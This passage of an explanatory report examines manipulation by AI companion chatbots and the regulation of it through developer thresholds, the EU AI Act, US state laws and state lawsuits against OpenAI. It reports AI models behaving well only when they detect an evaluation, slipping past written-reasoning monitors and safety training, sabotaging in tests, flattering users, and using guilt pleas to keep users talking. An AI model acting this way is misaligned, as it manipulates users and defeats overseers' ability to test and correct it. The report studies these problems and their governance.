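Similarly, a developer might train a companion model on thousands of polite goodbyes, and the model might still use guilt when someone cancels a subscription. Teaching the model why a false plea is unfair might carry over better to cancellations. Kutasov and colleagues didn't test this, and blackmail is a poor substitute for guilt because it works by threat, so a model could learn not to threaten people and still learn to make them feel guilty.

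On the sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The researchers think the model was partly detaching from the character that its safety training had shaped. Companion apps routinely give a model a new name and personality, so they could weaken the effect of its safety training in the same way. Sonnet 4 is an old model, and the result may not hold for newer ones.

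Anthropic's researchers differ in emphasis on how well such training works. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports more encouraging results from AI agents that devised training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat methods that 28 experienced researchers devised in up to eight hours each.

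These findings are compatible because Chen and colleagues chose problems that researchers can already measure well. Manipulation through moral feelings is harder to measure. A developer could train a model to use fewer cues such as guilt and false urgency, but the model might then learn to apply pressure that a detector for those cues misses. Similarly, when Williams and colleagues filtered their booking assistant's training data, it switched to a subtler tactic.

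### Company thresholds and outside evaluation

Developers also set thresholds for dangerous abilities and test new models against them. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frameworks for doing this, according to the second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Most of this work is voluntary, though a few governments have begun to require parts of it by law.

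Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation, which the company called "exploratory" in March 2026. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes the threshold as covering models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. The company studies Gemini's covert persuasion as part of testing models against this threshold.

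The threshold's definition leaves out much of what an indifferent system might do. It concerns misuse, so it fits a criminal who gives a model a covert goal better than a model that learns to manipulate people from users' ratings. It also requires severe harm. King defines harmful manipulation as exploiting people's vulnerabilities to trick them into harmful choices, which excludes tactics that lead someone to a harmless or good choice. DeepMind also measures Gemini's propensity to manipulate, which could reveal a problem that the threshold would miss.

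OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four kinds of catastrophic risk, and in 2024 the company rated GPT-4o a medium risk in that category. It removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, after deciding to track only risks that could cause severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm also had to be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said persuasion didn't meet its criteria and that it would deal with the risk through its rules on political use, its investigations of misuse and the Model Spec.

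This decision is defensible. The effects of persuasion on political opinion are usually modest and temporary, unlike those of a biological weapon, and keeping persuasion in the same framework could distract from deadlier risks. But the decision assumes that other safeguards will catch smaller harms. In the same month, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users. It wouldn't have come close to the framework's definition of severe harm, and the company's other checks failed to stop it.

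Outsiders can check some of these judgements. DeepMind has published the materials needed to repeat its studies, so other researchers could run them on any model they can talk to. Government evaluators can also study longer-term effects on users, as the UK AI Security Institute did in the four-week trial of relationship-seeking models.

Tests before release are becoming less reliable because models more often distinguish a test from real use, as Bengio and colleagues report. A model might therefore avoid guilt appeals only when it detects an evaluation. Reading a model's written reasoning may also be becoming less informative. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its thinking, and that OpenAI has reported a similar decline in how well it can monitor GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore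 working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

For companion apps, the most useful evidence is in the companies' records. An evaluator who opens a new account can see how a character treats a stranger, but not what it tells someone who has confided in it for six months. Sharma and colleagues' work on Claude shows that a company can study such records with automated tools. Outside evaluators would need similar access, with protection for users' privacy, to find out whether a character becomes more manipulative as users become attached.

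### How the European Union's ban would apply

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain kinds of manipulation by AI. Suppose an app called Ember has a character that tells every departing user, "I'll be awake all night if you go." Sofia, who lives alone, talks to it every evening. Ember breaks the Act's main ban on manipulation only if it meets three tests.

The first concerns technique. The app must use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones. Sofia can read the plea, so it isn't subliminal, but it is deceptive if she believes it, because the character won't be awake. If Ember's makers wrote the line to keep people talking, the technique is fairly clearly purposeful. This is less clear if the model learned the line from users' reactions. The ban covers systems that distort behaviour even if that wasn't their objective, and the Act's explanatory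 text adds that a company need not have intended the harm. Neither point fully settles whether a technique that nobody chose is purposeful.

The plea must also materially distort Sofia's behaviour, which means it must appreciably impair her ability to make an informed decision and lead her to a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made. The experiment with Jessie is only weak evidence of this, since the guilt appeal kept people for just 26 extra seconds on average. Ember's records would be better evidence, especially if the company had randomly assigned different goodbyes to see which kept people longest.

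Finally, the distortion must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Staying up an extra ten minutes wouldn't count. If Sofia lost sleep for months, dropped her friends or spent her savings on the app, that might count, since the explanatory text mentions serious effects on health and finances and includes harms that build up over time. A regulator would still have to connect the harm to the pleas. Sofia may have been sleeping badly before she downloaded Ember, and loneliness could explain both her insomnia and her use of the app.

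A separate ban protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability, or a particular social or economic situation. It applies if a system exploits that vulnerability, distorts behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm, even if the system uses no manipulative technique. It would clearly cover Ember if Sofia were 13. Loneliness isn't on the list, so a lonely but otherwise healthy adult may get no extra protection.

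These bans have applied since February 2025. National authorities enforce them, and since August 2025 companies that break them have faced fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But other laws may be easier to use against a companion app. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's developer €5 million in a case about privacy and the lack of effective age checks, so it didn't have to prove that Replika had manipulated anyone.

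The Act has separate duties for companies that develop general-purpose models, such as the one Ember might run on. These companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. For the most powerful models, the Code lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers must assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. It describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. A political campaign would fit that description more easily than Ember. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine model developers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

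### American rules for companion chatbots

Some American states have written laws for companion apps, but these mostly deal with disclosure and suicide. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires companion apps to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. The apps must also notify users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and every three hours in long ones.

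California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, has similar rules on suicide and requires a notice when a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human. At least every three hours, the company must remind users it knows are children to take a break, and it must take steps to keep the chatbot from showing them sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation without having to prove a large financial loss.

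Ember could comply with both laws and still tell Sofia that it would be awake all night. The notices would remind her that the character is an AI, but she already knows that, and AI labels have done little to reduce persuasion. An early version of the California bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage more use, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

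A 2026 bill in Washington State, House Bill 2225, would keep companion chatbots from using certain techniques on minors, including simulating distress, loneliness or guilt when the user wants to leave. Jessie's plea fits that description almost exactly. An inspector could check for this technique by repeating De Freitas and colleagues' audit, without showing that any child came to harm.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

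General consumer protection law also applies to chatbots. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. According to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users to plan violent attacks. Iowa's attorney general accused the chatbot of "pretending to be their fake friend".

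The states still have to prove these allegations. OpenAI responded that no system can be perfect and pointed to its protections for teenagers, including parental controls and break reminders. *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that defence. Florida had sued in June and the Canadian province of British Columbia in September, and there are dozens of private suits.

OpenAI's own account of its April 2025 update supports the claim that ChatGPT was at one time too agreeable. The account doesn't establish that the company wanted ChatGPT to be that way, or that ChatGPT caused any particular person's delusion or death.

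The suits may not settle much about manipulation even if the states win. They rest on state consumer protection laws (AsiaOne, *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*, 2026), which generally prohibit unfair or deceptive business practices. A court could find that OpenAI misled the public about ChatGPT's safety without deciding whether ChatGPT had manipulated anyone in conversation. A penalty could still change how companies train their models by making excessive agreeableness expensive.

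### Rules about harm and rules about technique

Lawmakers can prohibit manipulation that causes harm, or prohibit particular techniques whether or not anyone can prove harm. The choice matters because existing rules differ greatly in how they would treat Ember's plea to an adult.

| Rule | What it targets | Does it require harm? | Would it stop Ember's plea to Sofia? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's constitution | Emotional appeals that aren't accurate and relevant | No | Probably, if Ember ran on Claude and the training worked |
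| Google DeepMind's threshold | Ability to change beliefs and behaviour systematically | Yes, severe | No |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulative, deceptive or subliminal techniques | Yes, significant | Only with evidence of serious harm |
| California's Senate Bill 243 | Missing notices and safeguards | No | No |
| Washington's House Bill 2225 | Listed techniques, including guilt at goodbyes | No | No, because she is an adult |

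The argument for requiring harm is that emotional appeals are common. Charities, parents and advertisers all use guilt, and a regulator who could punish any such appeal would have enormous power over speech. The AI Act's explanatory text accordingly exempts common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with other laws. A harm requirement also directs attention to the cases that matter most and gives companies some assurance that they won't be fined just for running an emotional advert.

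But harm can be large in total and still too small to prove for any one person. If Ember handled ten million goodbyes a day and its plea added 26 seconds to each, as Jessie's did, the pleas would take up about 72,000 hours of people's time every day, though nobody would have lost enough to complain. If process harm is real, a law that applies only to harmful outcomes also doesn't cover it, even when the evidence for it is perfect.

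The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive shows how a rule about technique can work. It bans some sales tactics in all circumstances, including explicitly telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood will be at risk if they don't buy. A regulator needs to show only that the trader made this guilt appeal. A drawback of such rules is that they can also prohibit true and relevant appeals to compassion, as this one does when the trader really would lose the job.

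A ban on emotional pleas by companion apps at the end of a conversation would also prohibit some justified ones. Suppose a user tells a support chatbot that life isn't worth living and then says goodbye. "Please don't go yet, I'm worried about you" uses the same pressure as Ember's plea, but most people would want the chatbot to send something like it. An exception for emergencies would allow this, but companies might then describe ordinary goodbyes as causes for concern.

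Lists of banned techniques also go out of date quickly when a system learns from results. If the law banned making users feel guilty for saying goodbye, a model trained to maximise time in the app could switch to curiosity hooks, which kept people talking to Jessie much longer anyway. The rule would remove the most offensive messages without reducing the app's influence on users.

It may be better to regulate how a system comes to choose its messages. Regulators could ask companies what they reward in training, whether they test different goodbyes to see which keeps people longest, and how a model's messages change when its goal does. Klenk, like Pepp and colleagues, holds that manipulation depends on why a method of influence is used, and a company's training records are better evidence of that than a transcript. Such a rule would not cover the worried support chatbot if its makers had trained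 it to keep people safe. It would cover both Ember's plea and the curiosity hook if the company had selected them because they kept users longer. But regulators would have to inspect training methods that companies treat as trade secrets, and the rule would do little about a scammer who runs an open model and keeps no records.
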